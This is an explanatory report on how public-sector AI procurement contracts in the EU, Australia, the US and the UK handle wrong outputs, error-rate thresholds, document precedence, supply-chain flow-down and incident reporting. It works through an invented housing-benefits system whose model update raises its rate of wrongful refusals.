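# What public sector AI contracts say about errors, liability and escalation

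## The contracts and clauses examined, and how they bind

Governments buy most of the artificial intelligence they use from private companies. The contract between the public body and the company settles what the company must deliver and report, who may change or stop the system, and who pays when it fails. Ordinary software contracts cover some of this, but they are designed for products that behave the same way until someone installs a new version. An AI system can give a wrong answer while working as designed, and its behaviour can change when a developer further up the supply chain replaces the underlying AI model. Since 2023, several governments have therefore published model clauses for public bodies to copy or adapt. These clauses are binding only once they are part of a signed contract.

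In this report, the buyer is the public body that signs the contract and uses the system, and the supplier is the company that signs with it, whether or not that company built the model. The texts call them "Public Organisation" and "Supplier" in the European Union, "Buyer" and "Seller" in Australia, and "Government" and "Contractor" in the United States.

### How a government AI purchase is put together

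In an invented example, a benefits agency pays a supplier $2 million a year for a system that decides 2,500 housing claims a week, or about $15 a claim. The system wrongly refuses 1% of claims, or 25 a week. Then the supplier updates the model and the rate rises to 4%, or 100 a week. Nobody notices for six weeks, during which the system decides 15,000 claims and wrongly refuses 600. The old model would have wrongly refused 150, so the update accounts for the other 450, even though no server went down and nobody hacked the system.

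An agency's contract is a stack of documents. The base is often a framework agreement, which a central purchasing body negotiates once and individual agencies then order from. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates many of these agreements, mainly through its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-running contracts with commercial firms. AI companies also sign government-wide deals of this kind. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported one that gives federal agencies 40% off usage of the Claude models, with no minimum purchase.

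The agency then places an order, which fixes the job, the quantity and the price. Special clauses on AI, security or privacy may appear in the framework, in the order, or in a schedule attached to either. The supplier adds its own terms of service, a usage policy, and perhaps a licence that staff accept by clicking "I agree" when they first log in. Part of the product may also come from another company that never signed anything with the agency. For example, the firm that sold the housing system may have written the claims software itself but rented the language model inside it from such a company.

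### The European, Australian and other texts

The European Commission first published AI procurement clauses on 29 September 2023 and revised them after the EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024. The revised set, *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other AI, and a commentary. The full version, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (February 2025), is written as a schedule to a main agreement. Buyers do not have to use it. The Commission calls it a working document that does not reflect an official position, and leaves full responsibility with whoever adopts it.

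Once both sides sign, these voluntary clauses become ordinary contractual duties. The supplier must keep the system in line with them from Delivery, when it tells the buyer the system is ready for use, until the agreement ends. How much the buyer gains depends on how the parties draft the contract. The Commission marks several useful rights as optional, including real-time access to the system's logs and the supplier's help in explaining individual decisions. It also leaves annexes for the parties to fill in, including the one that defines the system's intended purpose.

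The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The model clauses predate that proposal, so a buyer has to check the current version of the Act for the date. The housing agency's contract can still impose these duties before the Act does, because a supplier that has signed the clauses owes the agency compliance from Delivery, even if no regulator can yet enforce the matching legal duty.

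Australia first published separate clauses and later a complete contract. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a legal update from the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), describes the clauses that the Digital Transformation Agency published on 17 March 2025. One part covers suppliers that use AI to provide another service, such as a consultant who drafts reports with it. The other covers bespoke AI systems, such as a chatbot for a government website or a tool that helps officials decide cases. AGS warns that the clauses are not a complete contract. Buyers choose the clauses that suit the use and its risks, then add them to a contract under the federal digital marketplace panel or to another agreement.

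The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* is a whole contract, from price and insurance through to termination, with the AI terms in the fifth of its six sections. It is for AI that the supplier provides as a cloud service, and the agency offers it as guidance only. The buyer has to choose between two sets of AI clauses:

- Use Case 1 is for an off-the-shelf system. The buyer refines the system itself and monitors those refinements.
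- Use Case 2 is for an off-the-shelf system that the supplier also refines, configures and monitors, or for a bespoke system that the supplier builds.

In the housing case, if the agency had bought under Use Case 1 and tuned the system to its own rules, it and the supplier could disagree over whether the supplier's update or the agency's tuning caused a jump in refusals. Under Use Case 2, the supplier is responsible for both updates and tuning.

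The United Kingdom publishes its Model Services Contract for complex service purchases of every kind, including AI, and departments adapt it to each purchase. Other governments mainly issue instructions to their own officials. Memorandum M-25-22, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies on how to acquire AI. It binds the agencies, and binds suppliers only through the terms an agency puts into a contract. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also addresses federal departments. Japan's Digital Agency attached a contract checklist to its 2025 guideline on buying and using generative AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US public bodies that began as a San José city initiative, offers a template vendor agreement, which is closer to an actual contract than these government instructions are.

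### How the GSA clause took its present form

In the United States, GSA released a draft of clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation on 6 March 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) alerted contractors to it a week later. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* pointed out that the clause covered AI that a supplier used in its work as well as AI that it delivered. The clause allowed only American AI systems, gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

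Industry objected to the AI clause and asked for more time. GSA (2026) took comments until 3 April and left the clause out of the Schedule update it was intended for, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

GSA published the redraft in the Federal Register on 17 June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. It narrowed the clause to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compared the two drafts. The redraft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for models under US control and limited the licence to the purposes of the contract. It also exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word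 processors, and models "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase, a phrase that GSA did not define.

At the end of September, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's codified regulation before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the deviation stands until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Its effective date was 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November.

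According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026), the final clause covers purchases of an LLM, a chatbot, an agentic system (one that plans steps and takes actions without approval of each) or a similar tool, where the language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. If the supplier uses such a model only in its internal systems, the clause is automatically removed from the contract. The article adds that GSA dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had criticised, and capped one category of the supplier's liability. But the government gained the power to suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems.

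In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the result a significant improvement on the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several areas that could keep technology companies out of the public market.

GSA's contracting staff must follow a deviation in place of the codified text. Jeffrey Koses, the agency's senior procurement executive, set out the rules in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), the memo to which GSA later added the AI clause. Officers must use the new wording in new solicitations and contracts from its effective date, and may use it earlier. For contracts already signed, the officer decides whether to add it. If the housing agency bought its system in 2025, the clause gives it no rights until an officer proposes to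 add it and the supplier accepts.

### Which texts would reach the housing system

Each text defines its scope differently, and some cover the housing system only under certain assumptions about how it works and how the supplier delivers it.

| Text | What it covers | The housing system |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses, February 2025 | High-risk AI, whatever the technique | Inside |
| Australian model clauses, March 2025 | Services in which the supplier uses AI; bespoke AI systems | Inside if bespoke; otherwise usable with tailoring |
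| Australian cloud template | AI supplied as a cloud service | Inside, unless it runs on the agency's own servers |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Inside |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | LLMs and tools built on them that handle government data | Inside only if a language model is a material feature |

Narrowing the clause between March and June left a gap that people arguing over foreign AI and ideology tended to overlook. A statistical model that scores claims without using a language model can wrongly refuse 450 extra households just as easily. The March draft would have required the supplier of such a model to give the government the clause's protections, but the final clause does not, so the agency must find its protection elsewhere in the contract.

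Published wording is good evidence of what a government thought worth asking for, but a poor guide to what suppliers accepted, because the signed contract may omit optional clauses, leave an annex blank or include a late concession. Published wording also does not show whether a buyer ever used its rights. Where an AI clause leaves something out, the main agreement or the general law may cover it. This matters most for the EU clauses, which are always part of a larger agreement, and least for the Australian cloud template, which is nearly a complete agreement.

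### When the documents conflict

Suppose the housing agency's contract obliges the supplier to warn it before changing the model. When first logging in, a caseworker clicks "I agree" to a licence that lets the supplier change the service at any time without notice. After six weeks of wrongful refusals, the agency complains that it had no warning of a change, and the supplier cites the licence the caseworker accepted. The outcome depends on the order of precedence, the rule that determines which document takes priority when parts of a contract conflict.

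Under the Australian cloud template, the agency keeps its right to a warning. Clause 4.2 ranks the contract terms first, then the contract details, then the other schedules, then any document that the contract incorporates by reference. Clause 4.4 makes terms unenforceable if the supplier tries to impose them through a click. The weak point is clause 4.3, which lets the parties add terms that the buyer has agreed to in writing and that appear in Item 10 of the contract details. The ranking in clause 4.2 is "subject to" clause 4.3, so a hurried official who pastes the supplier's standard terms into Item 10 may let in the same terms that clause 4.4 blocks when the caseworker clicks to accept them.

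GSA's March draft instead treated the AI clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first in the order of precedence under the government's general terms for commercial purchases. The draft also made the clause prevail over any conflicting commercial agreement, whether the supplier's or the model provider's. Wiley reports that the final clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including click-wrap terms (accepted with a click) and browse-wrap terms (supposedly accepted just by using a site). For example, if the clause requires notice of a change and the licence denies it, the clause prevails.

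An order of precedence only settles conflicts, however, and many terms that hurt a buyer don't conflict with any other term. If the click-through licence also barred complaints made more than 30 days after an output, and the agency noticed the problem after 42 days, it would be too late to complain about anything the system decided in the first 12 days. If the protective clause has no deadline for complaints, the two terms don't conflict, and the 30-day limit may stand unless some other rule of federal contracting removes it. The Australian template does better here because clause 4.4 excludes the click-through terms whether or not they conflict with the contract.

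The EU clauses are a schedule to a main agreement, so the buyer has to make sure that the agreement ranks its schedules above the supplier's general conditions. If it ranks the general conditions first, they can override even a carefully drafted schedule.

A later document can also override an earlier one if the parties agree. The March GSA draft let the parties to an individual order agree to revise its paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and change management, but did not list those on incident reporting and human oversight as revisable. An agency eager to complete a purchase could therefore have given up its right to notice of model changes, even though the clause still appeared unchanged in the framework.

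### Who is bound further down the chain

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If the developer behind the housing system replaced the model and the supplier passed the new version on, the agency has a contract with the supplier but not with the developer, whose change caused the damage. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the supplier to put the same obligations into its contracts with subcontractors.

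GSA tried three versions of this within a year. The March draft, which had no elaborate flow-down, made the supplier responsible for compliance by any "Service Provider" whose AI it used, even one that was not a subcontractor. In June GSA replaced that single category with four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own companion clause, and the supplier had to work out which partner filled which role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, stressed that these duties applied throughout the supply chain, including to companies that might not be parties to the main contract.

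The final clause drops the four roles and ties the duties to the handling of data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had urged this over the summer, in a comment quoted by Will: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." According to Wiley, the supplier must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data, and a company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles such data itself. The supplier must use best efforts to vet and oversee these companies and must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also be able to show that it passed the clause down, and to produce its subcontractors' attestations and a record of its checks.

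Whether the flow-down reaches the developer depends on where the model runs, which the housing agency may never have asked about. If the supplier sends each claim to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the flow-down applies to it. If the supplier runs a licensed copy of the model on its own machines, the developer never sees a claim and, on the reported definition, seems to fall outside the flow-down, although its next version could raise refusals just as much. Even when the supplier has done everything the clause asks, some of its duties are weaker when someone else makes the decision. According to Law Zava, a technology writer who went through the final clause paragraph by paragraph, a supplier whose third-party provider withdraws a model need only pass on the news after hearing it and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement (*AI Contracts Need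 a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026).

Most of the technical duties in the EU clauses open with the words "The Supplier ensures", and the definition of the AI system includes new versions of it. A supplier that rents its model therefore owes the buyer the same result as one that built its own, and has to make its own arrangements with the developer. Clause 9.9 of the Australian cloud template extends provisions of the contract to subcontractors and personnel, and the template has an optional clause for resellers.

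All of these arrangements assume that the supplier can get the developer to agree. In its alert on the June draft, Crowell & Moring advised contractors to check whether their existing agreements with model developers and operators allowed them to pass the duties down or would have to be renegotiated. A small firm that rents a model on the developer's standard terms has little bargaining power. It may have to give the agency a warning that it has no right to demand from the developer.

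## When a wrong output counts as a breach

Once the housing agency knows which company the contract binds and which document prevails, it still has to show that the supplier broke a promise. The 600 wrongful refusals alone do not prove that.

A wrong output is a single incorrect result, such as refusing help to a claimant who is entitled to it under the housing rules. A defect is a fault that makes wrong outputs more likely, such as a new model that misreads payslips. A system fails to meet the specification when it misses a written requirement, such as a limit on wrongful refusals. A breach of contract occurs when the supplier fails to do something the contract requires it to do.

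Any of these can happen without the others. Before the update, the system wrongly refused 25 claims a week without any defect. A model that misreads a certain kind of payslip has a defect even if no claimant has sent one yet. If the system misses its specification because the agency sent it bad data, and the contract makes the agency responsible for that data, the supplier is not in breach. A supplier that hands over the system without the test records it promised is in breach even if every decision is right.

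### Why the contract needs an error rate

*Procuring trust*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the outputs of AI systems as "statistically plausible" rather than factually accurate. A buyer of such a system expects some errors. Treating every wrongful refusal as a breach would have put the housing supplier in breach every week from the start, including the weeks when the agency was satisfied. But if wrongful refusals could never amount to a breach, a rate of 40% would be as acceptable as 1%. The contract therefore needs to set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals.

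An error rate means little until the parties agree what it is a percentage of. Suppose that 2,000 of the 2,500 people who claim each week are entitled to help, and that the system correctly refuses the other 500. Before the update, the 25 wrongful refusals are 1% of claims but 4.8% of refusals. After it, the 100 wrongful refusals are 4% of claims but 16.7% of refusals. A supplier that had promised "an error rate below 5%" would then be in breach if the rate is measured against refusals, but not if it is measured against claims.

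Overall accuracy can fail to show the change at all. Suppose instead that the old model also wrongly approved 100 claims a week and the new one wrongly approves only 25. Total errors are then 125 a week, or 5%, both before and after the update, although 75 more households a week go without help they are entitled to.

The parties also have to agree on the period over which the error rate is measured. A long period can hide a temporary rise in errors. If the rate is 4% for six weeks and 1% for the other 46, the yearly average is about 1.35%, well below a 2% limit. A very short period makes the rate more sensitive to chance. At a steady 1%, the weekly number of wrongful refusals would usually fall between 15 and 35, so 33 in one week would be weak evidence of a fault. A jump to 100 is far too large to be chance, but the agency sees it only if someone checks the decisions.

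### The EU clauses and their blank annex

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's high-risk clauses, the supplier must design the system so that it achieves an "appropriate level of accuracy" and performs consistently. The required levels belong in Annex G, which contains only an instruction to describe them. If the agency signs without filling in that annex, it has a right to appropriate accuracy but no agreed way to tell whether the system is accurate enough.

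The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called Article 8 an "empty shell". The 2025 revision added only a cross-reference to the AI Act. He found the Commentary published with it equally limited, with little to show buyers how to put the clauses into practice or fit them into a larger contract. He called for a library of developed options for each annex.

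In 2023 Sanchez-Graells had already described how buyers would probably fill the blanks. Some would refer to technical standards, many of which did not yet exist. Others would negotiate the content with suppliers or ask bidders to propose it. In each case, the buyer would be accepting rules that someone else had written. He thought that very few public bodies had the skill to write demanding annexes themselves, and that those few would gain little from the model clauses.

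The best argument for leaving Annex G blank is that the Commission could not sensibly fill it in for everyone. An error rate that is tolerable for housing claims may not be tolerable for border checks, and many buyers would copy a default figure without asking whether it suited them. The clauses also deal with accuracy outside Article 8. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The technical documentation must give the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the buyer will use it. The instructions for use must state the accuracy the buyer can expect. An agency that left Annex G blank should therefore still receive some figures, and a better-prepared one could ask bidders for them and decide which to write into the annex.

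This reply shows that the clauses have more substance than Article 8 suggests, but it does not address the complaint about guidance. The supplier chooses the figures in its own documentation, and a description of expected performance is weaker than a promise to maintain it. A library of options also would not have to set one figure for every use. A worked Annex G for benefits claims, with a choice of measures and sample sizes, would help the housing agency without restricting what a border agency could choose.

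The wording of Article 8 creates another risk for buyers. It obliges the supplier to implement the security and robustness measures in Annex H, but says only that the accuracy levels "are described in Annex G", without obliging the supplier to meet them. A careful buyer would state in Annex G that the system *must achieve* those levels throughout the contract.

A clear figure in the annex makes other parts of the clauses easier to use. A supplier that has reason to think the system falls short must immediately take corrective action. If an audit finds a failure to comply and the supplier does not remedy it within the reasonable time the buyer sets, the supplier is automatically in default. The audit article calls such failures "defects", a term that could cover a missing document as well as a software fault.

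### The Australian, American and British standards

Clause 5.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's cloud template requires the supplier to provide the service to what its industry recognises as a high professional standard. The service must be fit for the purpose in Item 15 of the contract details and for other known purposes, and the supplier must meet or exceed "any Service Levels". A maximum error rate would naturally be set as a service level, but the word "any" means that a contract may have no service levels. The buying agency could also write the limit into Item 15, so that a system with too many wrongful refusals would be unfit for its purpose.

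The template has an optional clause on acceptance testing, in which the buyer checks the system against criteria it sets. If the system still fails after the time allowed, the buyer may treat the failure as non-compliance with the contract. The test can include a live run, which lasts 45 days by default under the federal digital marketplace terms. But under the same terms, the system counts as accepted if the buyer sends no result within 20 business days. A buyer that copied both defaults could therefore accept the system by not replying, before the live run had finished.

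Acceptance testing would not have caught the housing problem, because the system would have passed at 1% and the update came later. The test result would still give the agency useful evidence of what the supplier had been able to deliver.

Australia has separate clauses for suppliers that use AI to provide another service. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327*, these suppliers must carry out quality checks to confirm that AI outputs are accurate and reliable. A consultant who uses AI to write a report and skips the checks breaches that duty even if the report turns out to be right.

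The final GSA clause is weaker on accuracy. Its central duty, which Will quotes, is that the supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritises accuracy when users ask for factual information or analysis. A supplier could test an update carefully, miss a problem and still have made reasonable efforts. It could also argue that a decision on a housing claim is not an answer to a request for facts.

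The government has stronger rights to check the model than to complain about its errors. It may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, so the agency could measure wrongful refusals itself. It can also suspend use without proving a breach. The supplier must give notice of certain changes that degrade performance, so failing to disclose the update might be a breach even if the errors were not.

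In the United Kingdom, public buyers choose among several general-purpose contracts. The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) suggests using the Model Services Contract above about £20 million and the Mid-Tier Contract for simpler services below that value. For common goods and services, buyers use framework agreements from the Crown Commercial Service.

Under one set of framework terms from the Crown Commercial Service, the supplier must work to a professional standard, with reasonable skill and care, and follow good industry practice. What it delivers must also comply with the specification and with its own tender. So if the housing supplier's bid promised that the system would wrongly refuse no more than 1% of claims, the agency could rely on that promise even if the specification had no figure.

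The UK's dedicated purchasing system for AI also leaves the requirements to the buyer, who must state them in an order form and its schedules, according to the Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2020). The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page lists separate schedules for the specification and for service levels, either of which could hold an error rate.

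The Cabinet Office's *List of changes for version 1.3 of the Mid-Tier Contract* (2025) explains that UK law requires a buyer to set at least three key performance indicators (KPIs) for a public contract worth more than £5 million, unless it considers that KPIs would not be a suitable way to assess the supplier. The buyer must publish the KPIs, then assess performance against them and publish the result at least once a year. At $1.30 to the pound, a four-year housing contract would be worth about £6.2 million, which is above the threshold. But the agency could choose uptime, response time and helpdesk speed as its KPIs, and never measure wrongful refusals. If it did measure them but took only an annual average, it would see the harmless-looking 1.35%.

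### The housing case under each text

| Text | Main standard | Where the buyer can put a figure | A rise from 1% to 4% with no figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | Appropriate and consistent accuracy | Annex G | Arguable |
| Australian cloud template | Fitness for purpose; high professional standard; any service levels | Service levels or Item 15 | Arguable |
| GSA final clause | Reasonable efforts towards factual answers | The order's specification | Probably no breach if the supplier made those efforts |
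| UK framework terms | Specification, tender, reasonable skill and care | Specification or service levels | Arguable; stronger if the tender promised a figure |

If the contract sets no threshold, the agency's best argument is under the EU clauses, where it could say that a system whose wrongful refusals quadruple is not performing consistently. The supplier would answer that a 4% rate is still appropriate, perhaps because human caseworkers make as many mistakes. Under the Australian template, the agency would argue that a system which wrongly refuses 100 households a week is unfit to decide housing claims, and the supplier would point to the other 2,400 decisions. In the United Kingdom, without a promise in the tender, much would depend on how the supplier tested the update. All these arguments would need experts, and their outcomes are uncertain.

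A limit of 2% of all claims, measured over a short enough period, makes the rise a breach in all four systems. The systems then differ only in which part of the contract the supplier has broken. In the American case, that would be the specification in the agency's order, since the GSA clause sets no error rate.

A system can stay within an overall limit and still seriously harm a small group. Suppose that self-employed people make 250 of the 2,500 weekly claims, and that a different update affects mainly them. The system wrongly refuses 25 of their claims and 20 of everyone else's. The overall rate of wrong refusals is 1.8%, which is within the limit, but the rate for self-employed people is 10%. If the contract set a 2% limit for each group, that 10% rate would be a breach.

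Group limits would also catch the original rise to 4%. If the groups cover all claimants and the overall rate is 4%, at least one group must have a rate of 4% or more. The EU clauses make such limits easiest to write, because the supplier must already document accuracy for particular groups. Under the other texts, the agency would have to name the groups and ask for the figures itself.

### A draft accuracy term

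The following term would settle the housing case. The agency could put it in Annex G of the EU clauses, the Australian service levels, or the specification of an American or British order.

> (1) In each four-week period, the System must not wrongly refuse more than 2% of the claims it decides, or wrongly approve more than 2%. (2) In each twelve-week period, the System must not wrongly refuse more than 2% of the claims from any group listed in the Annex. (3) A decision is wrong if it differs from the one the Buyer's rules required, given the information the System had. (4) The Buyer measures each rate on a random sample of 400 claims, which trained staff decide again without seeing the System's decision. If the sample exceeds a limit, the Supplier may ask for a second sample of 400 from the same period, and the combined result counts. (5) A rate above a limit is a breach, even if another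 company's model caused it, unless the Supplier shows that the Buyer's data, rules or settings caused it. (6) A wrong decision within the limits is not by itself a breach of this term, but the Supplier must correct any fault it knows of.

The 2% limit on wrongful refusals is twice the system's normal rate of 1% and half the 4% rate after the update. Wrongful approvals also need a limit, because a system could otherwise meet the refusal limit by approving everyone. The agency would need to check the system's normal rate of wrongful approvals before setting that limit at 2% as well.

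A four-week period is short enough to catch the six-week problem. However the periods fall, at least one includes three or more of the bad weeks and so averages at least 3.25%. The first period with a rate above the limit would end between two and five weeks after the update. The period for groups is twelve weeks because separate samples require a lot of extra work. With two listed groups, staff would have to redo the decisions on about 167 claims a week, or nearly 7% of the caseload. The drawback of the longer period is that a fault affecting only one group may go unnoticed for most of it.

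The definition of a wrong decision protects the supplier when a claimant leaves out a document and sends it later. It also stops the parties from using successful appeals to measure the error rate. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and some appeals succeed on new evidence.

A sample of 400 is a compromise between cost and certainty. If the true rate is 1%, about one sample in fifty will exceed the 2% limit by chance, and if the true rate is 4%, about one in fifty will stay within it. With a sample every four weeks, a system with a true rate of 1% would fail a check on wrongful refusals about once in four years, and more often once the agency adds groups. The second sample reduces the risk of a false breach on any one check to less than 1 in 250.

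The rule on causes covers rented models, as the EU clauses do. The supplier must also prove any claim that the agency caused the problem, which is reasonable where the supplier controls the updates and logs. An agency that tunes the system itself should record each change, or it may be unable to answer such a claim.

The last part of the term prevents the 25 wrongful refusals in a normal week from becoming 25 contract disputes. It does not excuse a supplier that knows the model misreads a certain type of payslip and doesn't fix the fault because the overall error rate is still below 2%. Claimants keep any appeal rights they have under benefits law, since the agency and its supplier cannot remove those rights by contract.

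## What counts as an incident and who must be told

If the housing contract had included the accuracy term above, the rise in wrongful refusals would have been a breach, but the agency could not have acted on it until it knew about the rise. Most contracts address this with a duty to report incidents. How useful that duty is depends on how the contract defines an incident.

### Four definitions

A security incident is an event that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or information systems. An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, with or without a security failure. An AI hazard is a condition of an AI system that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not yet done so.

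The EU AI Act has a narrower term, the "serious incident". Under Article 3, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

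The same housing system could produce events that fit some of these definitions and not others.

| Event | Security incident | AI incident | AI hazard | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies bank details from the supplier's file store | Yes | No | No | No |
| A test shows that a new model misreads payslips, before it decides any claims | No | No | Yes | No |
| The new model goes live and wrongly refuses 75 more claims a week | No | Yes | Already past that stage | Depends on the harm |
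| A wrongly refused claimant loses their home and falls seriously ill as a result | No | Yes | Already past that stage | Yes |
| An intruder alters the model so that it refuses valid claims | Yes | Yes | Already past that stage | Depends on the harm |

Most organisations already have staff and procedures for the first and last rows. Data protection law in the EU and the UK reinforces this focus, because its 72-hour duty to tell the regulator about a personal data breach arises only after a breach of security. A security team could review the housing case in the third row and correctly conclude that it had nothing to report.

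### What triggers a notice

GSA's March draft required the supplier to report any confirmed or suspected "incident", using the security definition in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. That definition covers an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies".

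The first part of the definition does not fit the housing case. The supplier was entitled to update its model, no data leaked and the system stayed online. Misreading a payslip is not a loss of "integrity" either, because the statute uses that word to mean protection against improper modification or destruction of information, and the payslip itself is unchanged.

The agency's better argument relies on the word "law" in the second part. Refusing help to someone who is entitled to it breaks benefits law, so on a literal reading every wrongful refusal is an incident. The supplier would reply that "law" appears in a list of security rules, in a statute about information security, and that the draft sent the reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The draft's paragraph on preserving evidence also uses the term "security incident". The supplier would probably win.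 The literal reading would also have required about 25 reports a week to CISA while the system was working normally.

GSA's later texts added other triggers. The June draft still included "robust incident reporting" among its main obligations, according to Letson and colleagues, but Will mentions no such duty in describing the final clause. An agency that wants one should check its contract and, if the duty is missing, write it into the order. Two other notices in the final clause could matter in the housing case.

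The first gives the supplier seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change to the model that, among other things, degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. This is the closest match to the housing update in the American texts, although the supplier could dispute whether three more wrongful refusals per hundred claims are material.

The second is the 72-hour notice of a material violation, which differs from incident reporting. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes it as notice of a material violation *of the clause*. The clause sets no error rate, so a system can wrongly refuse 4% of claims without violating it. A data leak might trigger the notice if it resulted from a failure to protect government data as the clause requires. The June draft set a lower threshold, requiring notice of any known non-adherence by a company in the supply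 chain, material or not.

A supplier that recognises the degraded model but doesn't report it for a week has missed the deadline for the first notice. If that failure is a material violation, the supplier then has 72 hours to report it in a second notice.

The European Commission's high-risk clauses have a wider trigger. Article 13 requires the supplier to correct the system and inform the buyer as soon as it "considers or has reason to consider" that the system does not conform. No harm needs to have occurred, so the article can cover hazards as well as incidents. Its weakness is that it depends on the standard for conformity. If Annex G is blank, the supplier can decide that it has nothing to report, whereas a 2% limit would require it to give notice if it saw 4%.

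The same clauses require the supplier's quality management system to include "procedures related to the reporting of serious incidents". They do not define a serious incident, set a deadline or require the procedures to include telling the buyer. A supplier could satisfy this requirement with a procedure for reporting only to regulators.

Whether the housing update is a serious incident under the AI Act itself depends on who was refused and what happened to them. A payslip error that affects claimants at random may break only national benefits rules, which are not necessarily EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The case would be much stronger if the errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, because the EU's Race Equality Directive covers social protection and housing. It would be weaker for the self-employed claimants in the earlier example, because the directive does not cover discrimination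 by occupation. Serious illness after an eviction could also qualify, because the Act includes indirect harm, but someone would have to show that the refusal led to the illness.

The cloud template from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency comes closest to what the housing agency needs. Clauses 38.3 and 44.4, one for each of the template's two use cases, require the supplier to notify the buyer immediately of a known or suspected AI incident or AI hazard. In the ordinary sense of those terms, the 450 extra refusals are an incident, and the faulty model was a hazard before it processed any claims. The template covers cyber attacks and data breaches in separate clauses, so the supplier cannot argue that "incident" means only a security failure.

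The Australian template makes it optional to require suppliers to report malfunctions and incorrect outputs. A buyer who leaves this requirement out may not hear about a fault that the supplier considers harmless. For example, the supplier might see that the new model misreads some payslips but assume that caseworkers correct the results. It would then not suspect an incident or a hazard, so it would not have to tell the buyer. If the contract included the optional requirement, the supplier would have to report the malfunction regardless.

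UK contracts mostly rely on general duties. The Model Services Contract has rules on breaches of security and a category called "Notifiable Default", which includes a material failure to meet a key performance indicator and a material default that the supplier can remedy. A serious rise in wrongful refusals would qualify if one of the indicators measured it. The housing contract is well below the size the model contract is meant for, but the agency could copy the mechanism.

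The Crown Commercial Service's framework terms offer a less obvious basis for requiring notice. A supplier that suspects government data is corrupted, lost or sufficiently degraded must tell the buyer and suggest a remedy. "Government data" includes data that the supplier has to generate under the contract, which could include decisions on claims. The agency could therefore argue that 600 wrong decisions are corrupted data. A supplier would say that the clause is about damaged files, and few of its drafters are likely to have been thinking of decisions that are legible but wrong.

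### Who is told, and how soon

The GSA March draft required the supplier or its service provider to fill in CISA's reporting form and notify the contracting officer and any other contacts the government named. They had to do both as soon as possible, and within 72 hours of discovering the incident, then send daily updates until it was resolved. If these rules conflicted with those of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services, the FedRAMP rules applied. This probably explains why an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, described deadlines of between one hour and 72 hours, although the draft mentions only the 72-hour deadline.

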